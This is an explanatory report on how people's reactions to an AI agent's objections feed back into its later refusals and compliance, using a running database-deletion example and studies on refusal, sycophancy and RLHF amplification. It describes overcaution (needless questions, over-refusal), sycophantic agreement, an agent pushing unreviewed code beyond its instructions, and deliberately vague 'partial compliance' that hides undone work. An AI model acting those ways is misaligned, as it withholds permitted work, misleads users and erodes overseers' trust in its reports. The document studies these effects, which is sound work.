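# How people's reactions to an AI agent's objections shape its later refusals and compliance

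## How does a person's reaction to an objection reach the model?

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages and queries databases, usually over many steps, for the person or business that set the task. Most of the time an agent does what people tell it to do, but sometimes it objects. An *objection* here is any act by which an agent resists an instruction, such as refusing, pointing out a mistake, warning of a consequence, asking before going on or proposing another way to the same end. The response from the person in charge can change how the same model, or its successor, behaves the next time it has grounds to object.

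The companies that train the leading models want them to object in some cases. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, compares the model to a conscientious employee, who does not say yes to everything but respects the user's final decision. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a similar document for the Claude models, describes objections of different strengths. If a user wants Claude to fix a bug in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concern and should then try to fix it the user's way. If a request is truly ambiguous, Claude should ask. If it can't find an honest way to make a program pass its tests, it should tell the user rather than write code that tricks the tests. If Anthropic itself asks for something unethical, Claude may refuse as a conscientious objector.

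OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need judgment for situations their instructions do not address, and must stay faithful to human intent and oversight while they use it. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new passage limiting that judgment. A model may point out overlooked consequences, for example that the user might regret an angry email, but it must not treat its guess about what the user will come to want "as a decision the user has already made". On this view, an objection gives people information and leaves the choice with them.

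### One instruction, two databases

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to clean up a company's database and tells it to delete a table named `orders_old`. The agent first checks the logs and finds that the billing program read from the table an hour ago, so deleting it would break billing. Now suppose the engineer gives the same instruction, but the logs show no reads for a year and every row is also stored in another table. In this case, the agent should just delete the table.

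| | The agent objects | The agent deletes the table |
|---|---|---|
| The logs show that a program still reads the table | Justified objection | Wrong compliance |
| The table is an unused copy | Over-refusal | Right compliance |

A *justified objection* is one that a well-informed, impartial judge would endorse, given what the agent could know. For example, the engineer may have moved the billing program to a new table ten minutes ago, and the agent had no way to find out. Deleting the old table would then have done no harm, but the warning was still the right response to the logs. *Wrong compliance* means carrying out a request to which the agent should have objected. *Over-refusal* means needlessly refusing a request or needlessly questioning it, such as by asking "are you sure?" about a worthless copy.

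People who use coding agents complain both when agents fail to ask and when they ask or hand back work unnecessarily. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which sorts users' accounts of delegation gone wrong, has a category for each complaint. In one account of the first kind, a user wanted a few small changes to some code. The agent made them and sent them to the shared repository before the user had reviewed anything, and the user had to roll the work back. Nobody had told the agent to send the changes, so this goes beyond complying when it should have objected, but in both cases the agent fails to ask first. Another user had the opposite complaint about an agent that already had the files, straightforward instructions and explicit permission to edit.

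*XYEval* (2026) tests for wrong compliance directly. A second model plays the user and confidently proposes a step that will not help. In one version, the simulated user confirms the step regardless of the consequences if the agent agrees, and gives it up only after the agent has fully explained what is wrong with it. Holding out like this is *insistence*, which means repeating an instruction or contesting the objection after the agent has objected.

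How often an agent errs depends partly on its *threshold*, which is how sure it must be that something is wrong before it objects. An agent that queries every deletion will save the live table but waste the engineer's time over the copy, while one that queries none will save the engineer's time but lose the live table. To get both cases right, the agent has to use the logs to tell which deletion calls for an objection. The ability to tell such cases from those that don't call for one is its *discrimination*. An engineer's irritation can easily raise the agent's threshold, but it is much harder to see how irritation alone would improve its discrimination.

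OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a user asks the model to delete six months of old promotional emails. In the recommended answer, the model proposes archiving them so that the user can get them back, while in the answer marked as a violation, it starts deleting in bulk. But the same document warns against asking for multiple confirmations of trivial actions, because users may get used to confirming everything. An engineer who has clicked through twenty pointless questions may well click through the one about the billing program. Anthropic also sees drawbacks to caution, and writes that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'".

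### Who reacts, and what they can do

The engineer in the example is both operator and user, roles that larger products keep separate. The *operator* is whoever deploys and directs an agent; in the documents of the companies that train models, it is the business that builds a product on the model. The *user* is the person who talks to that product. Anthropic assigns these roles by position in the conversation, so one engineer can hold both. OpenAI calls the operator the "developer", but most writers on AI use that word for the company that trains the model, as this report does from here on.

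Operators are often absent from the conversation. They write their instructions in advance in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message, and some run automated pipelines with no human present. If an agent in such a pipeline stops to ask a question, nobody answers. The operator later finds the job unfinished and reacts to that.

A developer's paid raters compare answers under contract and have no billing program to lose. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, professional workforces currently produce the preference data for the most popular models, following long instructions that set out priorities and corner cases. Lambert also reports that it is an open question whether someone other than the prompt's writer should judge the answers, to avoid *sycophancy*, which is agreeing or complying to please a person despite the evidence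 or good judgment. By the same reasoning, the engineer who has just typed the order to delete may not be a good judge of a warning against it.

The engineer can heed the warning about `orders_old` by looking into the billing program and keeping the table, or override it by repeating the instruction or deleting the table by hand. The engineer can also click a thumbs-down button, which takes a second, or add a line to the agent's standing instructions, such as "do not ask before deleting tables", which also applies to future cases. Other options are to complain, to the developer or in public, or to switch to another product. None of these reactions establishes whether the agent was right, because people override correct warnings when they are in a hurry and tolerate silly ones when they are patient.

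The best record of how users respond to coding agents mostly covers reactions to things other than objections. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to have their work logged. In 45.7% of turns the user corrected the agent, rejected its output or reported a failure, and in another 4.5% the user interrupted it. The users were early adopters reacting to all kinds of agent work, and the agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. A language model labeled the users' messages as corrections, rejections, failure reports and other categories, but none of the labels records who was right. If the engineer angrily repeated the order to delete the live table, the message would probably be labeled a rejection, like a complaint about broken code.

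### Ratings that become training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for using people's judgments to change a model. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the running example, the prompt would contain the instruction and the log. In one answer, the agent would report that the table is gone. In the other, it would mention the billing program and ask whether to go ahead. The developer uses many such choices to train a *reward model*, a separate model that scores any answer to any prompt, so that the answers people preferred tend to get higher scores.

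The developer then uses those scores to adjust the agent's model. Researchers call this model the *policy* because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. The update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The usual objective also includes a penalty for moving too far from the policy that training started with (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*).

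The reward model carries people's reactions from one case to the next. No rater will see the engineer's database, so the score for a warning there has to come from patterns in other people's choices. If raters tended to prefer warnings that cited a log entry, such warnings may score higher. If they tended to prefer quick obedience, a warning scores lower whether or not the logs support it. Lambert also points out that the winning answer only has to beat the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. When both answers delete the live table, the rater can choose the more courteous one, and nothing in the data shows that an objection was missing.

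Products also collect judgments from their users, by showing two answers side by side or by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to one. Lambert writes that it depends on the application whether these choices train later models or only serve to compare existing ones. *Wink* (2026) describes a programming environment in which users can mark the agent with "Like" or "Dislike". Its list of misbehaviours counts any deviation from the user's original requirements as "specification drift". That definition would include an agent that renamed `orders_old` so that the engineer could restore it later, even if the rename had kept billing from breaking.

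According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company does not by default train on what its commercial customers send or receive. The exceptions are data from customers who opt in, for example by joining its Development Partner Program, and material that people report themselves, including through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Pressing either button sends Anthropic the entire related conversation, which it may keep for up to five years and may use for training. The owner of a team or enterprise account can turn these buttons off.

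So if the engineer overrides the warning and says nothing more, the episode normally stays out of Anthropic's training data, but one click on a feedback button can bring it in. The stored feedback may be incomplete, because it leaves out raw content from connectors (the links through which Claude reaches outside services) unless someone has copied that content into the conversation. If the agent had read the database logs through a connector, a later reader could find the objection and the thumbs-down without the full log that justified the objection. Consumer accounts work differently. The consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that the company will use chats and coding sessions to improve its models if the user has allowed it.

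### Complaints that change the next release

Ratings are processed automatically, but a developer's staff review complaints, usage figures and lost subscriptions, then decide whether to rewrite the published rules, change the instructions to raters, collect new training data or withdraw a model. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an over-agreeable version of GPT-4o. OpenAI says it will keep updating the *Model Spec* in response to feedback and what it learns from serving users. It also gives operators broad latitude because it expects those who put overly restrictive rules on their users to lose customers to competitors. Developers whose models refuse too much face the same pressure.

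This second route is slower than a reply in the conversation, but its effects are far wider, because a new release reaches every customer, including those who were content with the old one. People probably also report needless questions more often than failures to ask. An engineer notices a needless question at once and knows which product asked it. If the agent silently deletes the live table, the failure may surface days later in the billing, and the customers who get wrong invoices have no feedback button. People do complain that an agent failed to ask when the damage is quick to see, as with the code that went to the shared repository without review.

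### Reactions that stay with the agent

A reaction can also change what an agent does without any training. A model's response depends on everything in its *context*, the text it is currently given: the system prompt, the conversation so far, files of standing instructions and any saved memories. If the engineer answers the warning with "I know, delete it anyway", that reply becomes part of the context. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one from a source of equal authority, so the agent should normally go ahead. The model itself hasn't changed, so another customer's agent is unaffected.

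Standing instructions last longer. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) examines the rules that programmers write for their coding agents, some of which directly govern objections. Under one rule, the agent should offer two to four suggested answers with every question, and should not ask at all if its tools can supply the information. That rule makes sense in the running example, because the logs contain the answer in the twin case. Other rules prevent objections entirely. In one experimental condition, *XYEval* added an instruction to the agent's system prompt to follow the user's suggestions exactly and never deviate from them.

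Writing a rule does not ensure that the agent obeys it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) tested whether coding agents followed individual instructions in such files. Both compliance and the ability to verify it varied sharply, even between instructions of the same category. An average compliance rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular line, such as "ask before deleting", will have any effect.

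Memory carries a person's reaction into later sessions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's view of what people intend and prefer. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should adjust to a user's history without overgeneralising from it. This is difficult in the case of the engineer's override, because "delete it anyway" might express a general dislike of questions or only some private knowledge about `orders_old`. A reaction can also be lost. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software keeps only the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed.

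Settings determine how much a person may change in this way. OpenAI ranks its rules by authority. Nobody outside the company can override a "root" rule, but users can switch off a "user-level" one. The October 2026 revision moved one principle from root to user level, which is that the model should control the side effects of its actions, especially irreversible ones. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do.

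### Blocks that do not come from the model

Some refusals come from a filter, a separate program that many products use to screen requests or answers and block those it classes as forbidden. The person sees a refusal whether it came from the filter or the model. But when the filter blocks something, the model may have been ready to comply, or may never have received the request. Training the model does not change the filter.

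Developers maintain these systems separately from the model. OpenAI describes model behaviour as one part of its safety strategy and also runs automated monitoring for violations of its usage policies. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, so its safety systems can change while Claude stays the same. A database can also have a permission rule that rejects every deletion command. Such a rule stops the agent in both of the engineer's cases because it applies regardless of the logs. If the block is needless, the way to fix it is to change the rule. Anyone who counts refusals to find out whether a model has grown more cautious has to exclude these blocks first.

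## How do people react when an AI refuses or corrects them?

Most research on reactions to refusals studies people chatting with a model rather than running an agent. In a typical experiment, someone asks a question, the model answers or declines, and the person rates the response. Little depends on the outcome, and the refusal is often just a statement that the model cannot answer, unlike an agent's warning that a billing program still reads a table. But these ratings resemble the ones developers collect for training, so they give some idea of what raters reward.

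### A false answer or no answer

For *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 599 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw an AI's responses to 18 everyday questions, such as whether spicy food can cause ulcers. Some responses were true. Others were false versions of the true answer, which the researchers made by telling a model to change important details but keep the answer believable.

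One group saw only true and false answers. In the other four groups, two or four of the 18 responses were refusals. Some groups saw only the bare sentence "I'm unable to answer that question" or a near-identical version. Others also saw a short reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5, with these averages:

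| Refusals among the 18 responses | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two, without a reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four, without a reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

The false answers did not completely fool participants, who rated their accuracy at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with about 3.9 for true answers. But 3.1 is near the middle of the scale, so many people probably half believed the false answers, and a half-believed answer may well seem better than none. The wording of the question also favored answers over refusals, because it asked how satisfied people were with "the AI's answer", and a refusal contains no answer. When participants were asked at the end whether they would rather get some answer than none, average agreement was 3.03, which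 suggests that they were much more divided on the principle than in their satisfaction ratings.

Refusals did not damage people's opinion of the system as a whole. Overall evaluations, which covered trust, competence and usefulness among other things, did not differ significantly between the five groups. Admitting that it sometimes couldn't answer also didn't make the system seem more reliable when it did answer. Participants rated its answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. Preference training usually relies on people's judgments of individual responses, so it would reflect the low scores for refusals but not people's overall opinion of the system.

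Nahar and colleagues also measured each participant's need for cognitive closure, meaning a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. People high in this trait were about 1.9 points less satisfied with refusals than with answers, the same as everyone else. But they were worse at telling true answers from false ones, rating true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people low in the trait. They also rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that did, a preference that other participants did not reliably show.

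### Reasons, diversions and partial answers

Giving a reason helped when refusals were rare. When two of the 18 responses were refusals, a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, still more than a point below satisfaction with a false answer. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot make up for refusing too often. Repetition may also have weakened the effect, because participants who saw four explained refusals read each of the two stock reasons twice. An agent that cites a different log entry each time might keep its user patient for longer.

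In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) tested four styles of refusal: baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated. They tested each style on requests beyond the model's technical abilities and on requests that its social policies ruled out. People found the baseline, a brief denial with no reason, significantly more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally appreciated the diverting style. The sample was small, at about 105 people according to Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*.

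Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, added a response that does not look like a refusal. They asked 480 people in the United States to play a part while using a chatbot. Each request came with a motive, so that someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people with. The chatbot then gave one of five responses:

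- a flat refusal;
- a refusal with a reason;
- a redirection, which declines the request but offers related information;
- partial compliance, which sounds cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete;
- full compliance.

Participants liked full compliance best, whichever motive they had been given. Among the alternatives, they disliked flat refusals most and partial compliance least, with explained refusals and redirections in between. Partial compliance lowered positive ratings, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, less than half as much as flat refusals did.

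Partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, includes no statement that the model is holding anything back. In the database example, an agent responding this way would leave `orders_old` in place and report in general terms that the cleanup went well. The engineer might rate that highly while believing that the table is gone. Redirection, which openly declines before offering something else, scored worse, so partial compliance may be popular partly because people don't notice the refusal. An honest agent would have to give up that advantage. It could do the safe part of the job and then tell the engineer which part it had left undone and why. None of the five responses quite matches this combination.

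### Moral refusals lose the most votes

On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, read two models' responses and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled responses separated ethical refusals from technical refusals, which cited a technical limit or missing information. Ordinary responses won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. When the other response was an ordinary one, technical refusals won 13% and ethical refusals 4%.

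Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal feels like a judgment of the user's intentions, while a technical one only reveals a limitation. Another possible explanation is that the ethical refusals were more often unnecessary. A model without live data is right to decline a question about today's share prices, and a rival that answers may be giving invented numbers. But when one model declines to tell a joke on moral grounds and its rival tells a harmless one, the voter can see that the refusal was unnecessary. The votes do not show which reason voters had.

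Ethical refusals did better when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, which suggests that voters gave some weight to whether there were grounds to refuse. Refusals also did better when they were detailed and addressed the user's request.

Developers increasingly replace human judges with language models, whose biases differ from people's. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that model judges rate ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users do, but found no such gap for technical refusals. Zheng and colleagues found that the reward models they tested often gave partial compliance the lowest score of any refusal strategy, although people minded it least. Replacing human raters with automated ones may therefore change which objections are rewarded without making those objections any more justified.

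### Leaving, or trying again

Kireyev used two public collections of chat logs to test whether a refusal made users less likely to send another message. Unlike votes and satisfaction scores, which record opinions, this measures what people did. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared such cases, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the prompts. The analysis covered 15 models, most of them now old, and only prompts that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky.

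The data allowed a precise estimate for 13 combinations of model and log collection. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. In the other six, the effect could not be distinguished from zero. One of those six estimates, for GPT-3.5-turbo, suggested that users sent more messages after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to users retrying the request. Because retries count as continued engagement, an operator who relied on this measure alone could think annoyed users were satisfied.

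Kireyev's method uses only logs and costs about 30 cents per thousand conversations, so operators can afford to learn how many conversations their model's refusals cut short. The harm those refusals prevented does not appear in the logs, so the downside of refusing is much easier to measure than the benefit.

### When the model takes the user's side

When an AI corrects people instead of refusing them, they get a full response but may not like its content. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this with advice about personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often, on average, than human advisers did. Some of their material came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the community had decided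 the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States followed. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from one of these Reddit posts, then read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or, like the Reddit community, disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past over eight rounds with a model that was either sycophantic or critical.

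People preferred the sycophantic model on every measure. They rated its responses 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were about 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. After the live chat, they were 25% more convinced that they were in the right than people who had received criticism. In the imagined disputes, they were 43% and 62% more convinced. They were also 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

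Changing the presentation made little difference. In one experiment, making the reply warm and human-like rather than neutral and machine-like did not significantly change how right people felt or how they rated the reply's quality. In another, participants who were told that a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed it came from an AI, but sycophancy swayed both groups to a similar degree. Participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Asking raters to reward honesty may therefore not fix sycophancy, since they may sincerely see honesty in a response that agrees with them.

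The experiments had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear whether agreement raised the ratings or criticism lowered them. The difference matters for an agent because its usual alternative to warning the engineer about `orders_old` is to delete the table and report that the job is done, without praising the engineer's judgment. If flattery accounts for most of the gap in ratings, people might rate a factual warning almost as highly as plain compliance.

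Criticism also seems to have lowered people's ratings less than refusal did. In the live chats, the two models' quality ratings differed by about half a point on a seven-point scale. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a bare refusal scored about 2.5 points below a true answer on a five-point scale. The comparison is rough because the people, questions and scales all differed, but it fits the finding that people react worst to a refusal that gives them nothing to use.

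### Wrong or unwelcome?

A person may give an objection a low rating because it was mistaken or because they didn't want to hear it. A developer would like to train on the first reaction and ignore the second, but a single rating doesn't distinguish them. Correctness clearly affects people's reactions, since participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were more satisfied with true answers than with false ones. But they also preferred a doubtful answer to a refusal, and Cheng and colleagues' participants rated replies lower when they agreed with the Reddit community's verdict.

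The study by Zheng and colleagues comes closest to separating people's reactions to mistaken refusals from their reactions to unwelcome ones, because it varied the user's motive as well as the chatbot's response. Participants playing a malicious user reacted more negatively to a refusal than those playing a harmless one, the opposite of what we would expect if people punished only mistakes. This seems to show that people punish refusals for being unwelcome, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, the researchers could not confirm that participants stayed in their roles. Second, only the participants saw the motive. The chatbot's responses were written in advance for a neutrally worded request, such as one for classic jokes, which gave it no grounds to refuse. Judged by the request alone, the refusals to "malicious" users were also over-refusals.

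In the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues had a verdict from Reddit users that participants did not see, and participants preferred the reply that contradicted it. This is stronger evidence, although the Reddit users may not have been well informed or impartial, and some participants may have had good reasons to disagree with the verdict. The live chats had no outside verdict. The critical model disapproved of whatever the participant had done, so it must have criticised some people unfairly and may have deserved the lower ratings they gave it.

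A better test would use the two databases from the first section and split engineers into four groups. Two groups would see an agent give an identically worded warning that a program may still need `orders_old`, but the logs would show recent reads of the table for one group and an unused copy for the other. The remaining two groups would see the agent delete the table without comment, one in each situation. If the engineers care only about correctness, they should rate the warning above silent deletion for the live table and below it for the copy. If they rate the warning lower in both cases, they are penalizing it for being unwelcome, or they have not looked at the logs.

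To find out which, the researchers could show the engineers what happened to billing and ask them to rate the agent again. If the ratings changed a lot, that would mean the first ones mostly reflected ignorance of the outcome. They could also ask the engineers to rate separately whether the agent was right and whether they liked its response, much as Nahar and colleagues did with accuracy and satisfaction. A second engineer with no deadline could rate the same sessions, which would show how much the first engineer's hurry affected the score.

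Existing chat logs could help too. Kireyev's method already compares nearly identical prompts, so independent judges could label which ones deserved a refusal. If users left just as often after deserved refusals as after needless ones, that would suggest they were reacting to the refusal itself and not to the model's mistake.

### From chat users to people running agents

None of these experiments put a professional in charge of an agent that objected to an instruction. Most participants were members of the public paid to take part, and the votes and logs came from people using chatbots. The coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected are closer to agent work, but they don't show whether the person was right. Neither do the records of approvals and interruptions that a later section covers.

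Professionals could react better or worse to an AI's objections than chat users do. An engineer has reason to value a correct warning, because they would have to repair the billing program after a bad deletion and can check the warning against the logs in a minute. A participant on Prolific, by contrast, loses nothing by accepting a false answer about ulcers. But the engineer also has deadlines, which could make any interruption unwelcome.

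The objections also differ. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts refusals by the main reason the model gives, such as a claimed lack of ability or the model's own rules. A user can do little with either reason. The warning about `orders_old` is based on a fact about the engineer's database, which the engineer can confirm or correct, and it leaves the decision open. People may therefore dislike a specific warning less than findings about "I am unable to answer" suggest.

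Agents also work with the same people for much longer. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health support, treats a refusal as an experience that develops over a conversation, but most of the experiments above collected reactions to single responses. Nahar and colleagues showed people several refusals, but in random order, so they could not test whether one refusal changed how people judged the next answer.

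## How do ratings become a tendency to object or comply?

People in the experiments above gave refusals low ratings and often preferred replies that took their side. Two formulas that describe an idealised version of RLHF predict whether a model trained on such ratings would lose only its needless objections or the justified ones too. The experiments that test this account use question-answering chatbots, many of them small open models, so the results may not carry over to agents.

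### From choices to scores

A rater only chooses between two responses, but training needs a score for each one. The usual way to get from one to the other is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that every response has a reward, and that the chance of a rater preferring response y to response y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

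Here x is the prompt, r is the reward and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, people choose each one half the time. With a gap of 1, they choose the response with the higher reward about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. The developer looks for the rewards that make people's actual choices most probable. Adding 10 to every reward would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

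The reward depends on the prompt as well as the response, so a reward model could score the same warning about `orders_old` highly when the logs show a program reading the table, and poorly when they show that the table is an unused copy. It will learn this distinction only if raters chose differently in the two situations.

### From scores to behaviour

The developer then trains the policy to earn high rewards without moving too far from where it started:

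$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the new policy π. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much π differs from the base policy, which is the model before this stage of training. The number β sets how hard training pushes: the larger it is, the weaker the penalty. (Many papers attach β to the penalty instead, which reverses its meaning.) The best possible policy has a simple form:

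$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(β × reward), and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A response that the base policy would never give keeps a probability of zero, however much raters would have liked it.

An invented agent objects in 60% of cases like the live table, where it should, and in 10% of cases like the unused copy, where it shouldn't. Raters prefer compliance 73% of the time in both kinds of case. That corresponds to a reward gap of about 1, so we can set the reward to 1 for complying and 0 for objecting. With β at 1, training multiplies the weight on complying by e, about 2.72, and leaves the weight on objecting unchanged, before the two are rescaled to sum to 1. For the live table, complying then has a weight of 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09 and objecting has a weight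 of 0.6, so the new objection rate is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.09), or 36%.

| What raters prefer | Objects to deleting the live table | Objects to deleting the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% |
| Compliance, 73% of the time in both cases | 36% | 4% |
| The objection for the live table and compliance for the copy, each 73% of the time | 80% | 4% |

When raters prefer compliance everywhere, the agent makes fewer justified objections as well as fewer needless ones. Training divides the odds of objecting by 2.72 in both cases, so the odds for the live table are still 13.5 times the odds for the copy, and the agent is no better at telling the two cases apart. When raters prefer the justified objection, that ratio rises to about 100. A developer who tested the compliance-trained model only on harmless requests would see needless objections fall from 10% to 4% and might call it an improvement,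 without seeing that justified objections had also fallen.

Raters may also disagree. Suppose half of them read the logs and prefer the warning about the live table 73% of the time, while the other half skip the logs and prefer deletion just as often. Together they split 50–50, so the reward gap is zero and the objection rate stays at 60%. The developer would see the same split if every rater were indifferent. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) explains that pairwise comparisons identify only the combined pattern of choices, and that hidden differences in context or between raters can make it impossible to recover what produced it.

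### What decides the direction

In practice, some warnings earn far more than others. Shapira and colleagues prove a theorem that covers this case. Let g be 1 if a response shows some behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, and 0 if it doesn't. Then training changes the frequency of the behaviour by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

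The covariance is positive when the base policy's responses that show the behaviour tend to have higher values of e^(βr) than those that don't. The behaviour then becomes more common. If the covariance is negative, it becomes rarer. In the live table example, let g be 1 when the agent deletes the table and 0 otherwise. The covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × (2.72 − 1) = 0.41, and dividing by Z = 1.69 gives 0.24. Deletions therefore rise from 40% to 64%, which matches the value given in the table.

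By this account, biased ratings do the most damage when the base policy is about equally likely to object or comply, because the product of those two probabilities (here 0.4 × 0.6) is largest then. The product is close to zero when the policy almost always does one or the other. If the agent had objected to deleting the live table 99% of the time, the same biased ratings would have lowered that only to 97%.

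When β is small, the direction of change depends only on average rewards. Agreement with false beliefs increases if agreeing responses get higher rewards on average than correcting ones, a difference Shapira and colleagues call the mean reward gap. When β is large, a few responses with very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose every deletion of the live table gets a reward of 1. Nine warnings in ten are vague and get 0, while one in ten quotes the log entry and gets 3. The average reward for a warning is only 0.3, so training at β = 0.5 lowers the objection rate from 60% to 55%. At β = 2, the rate rises to 89%, and nearly all the warnings quote the log. Compliance could increase in the same way if a few deletions came with unusually persuasive reports.

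Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy on it. In *best-of-N* sampling, the policy produces N responses and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar theorem for this method, based on how a response's reward ranks among the base policy's responses. If compliance always outscores objection, then with N = 2 the agent objects only when both samples are objections, which happens in 36% of live-table cases and 1% of copy cases. The size of the reward gap makes no difference. If the reward model had learned raters' preferences exactly, raters who preferred compliance 51% of the time would therefore reduce objections as much as raters who preferred it 73% of the time.

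### How raters create the gap

Only mixed pairs, which set an agreeing response against a correcting one, can create a reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses. Shapira and colleagues convert the agreeing response's win rate in each mixed pair into log-odds and average these over the pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, each pair's log-odds equals its reward gap, so the average equals the mean reward gap.

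The average reward depends on how decisively a response wins as well as how often. Suppose deletion beats a vague warning 60% of the time but loses 99% of the time to a warning that quotes the log, and one warning in ten quotes the log. Deletion then wins 54% of comparisons, but warnings have a slightly higher average reward.

Real reward models don't fit raters perfectly. Shapira and colleagues show that raters' bias still determines the sign of the gap as long as the bias is large compared with the model's error. That error can be considerable. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on features such as length and flattery, and the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. It traces these conflicts to training data in which those features were unevenly spread between chosen and rejected responses. A reward model can therefore penalise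 warnings more or less than the raters did.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, and that using independent raters would therefore make models less sycophantic. They have not tested this.

### A penalty for agreeing

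Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It applies to prompts in which the user's belief is false, and subtracts a fixed amount λ from the reward of every response that agrees with it:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting responses. The resulting policy is closer to the one ordinary RLHF would have reached than any other policy that agrees with the false belief no more often than the base policy did. In the worked example, m₁ is e and m₀ is 1, so λ is 1. Subtracting 1 from the reward for deleting the live table raises the objection rate from 36% back to 60%.

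The penalty undoes the damage from biased ratings, but it doesn't teach the agent to object more often than it did at the start. Reaching 80% requires a reward that favours justified objections. The penalty must also apply only where the request is mistaken. If the developer penalised every deletion, needless objections to deleting the copy would also return to 10%, undoing the one useful effect of the ratings.

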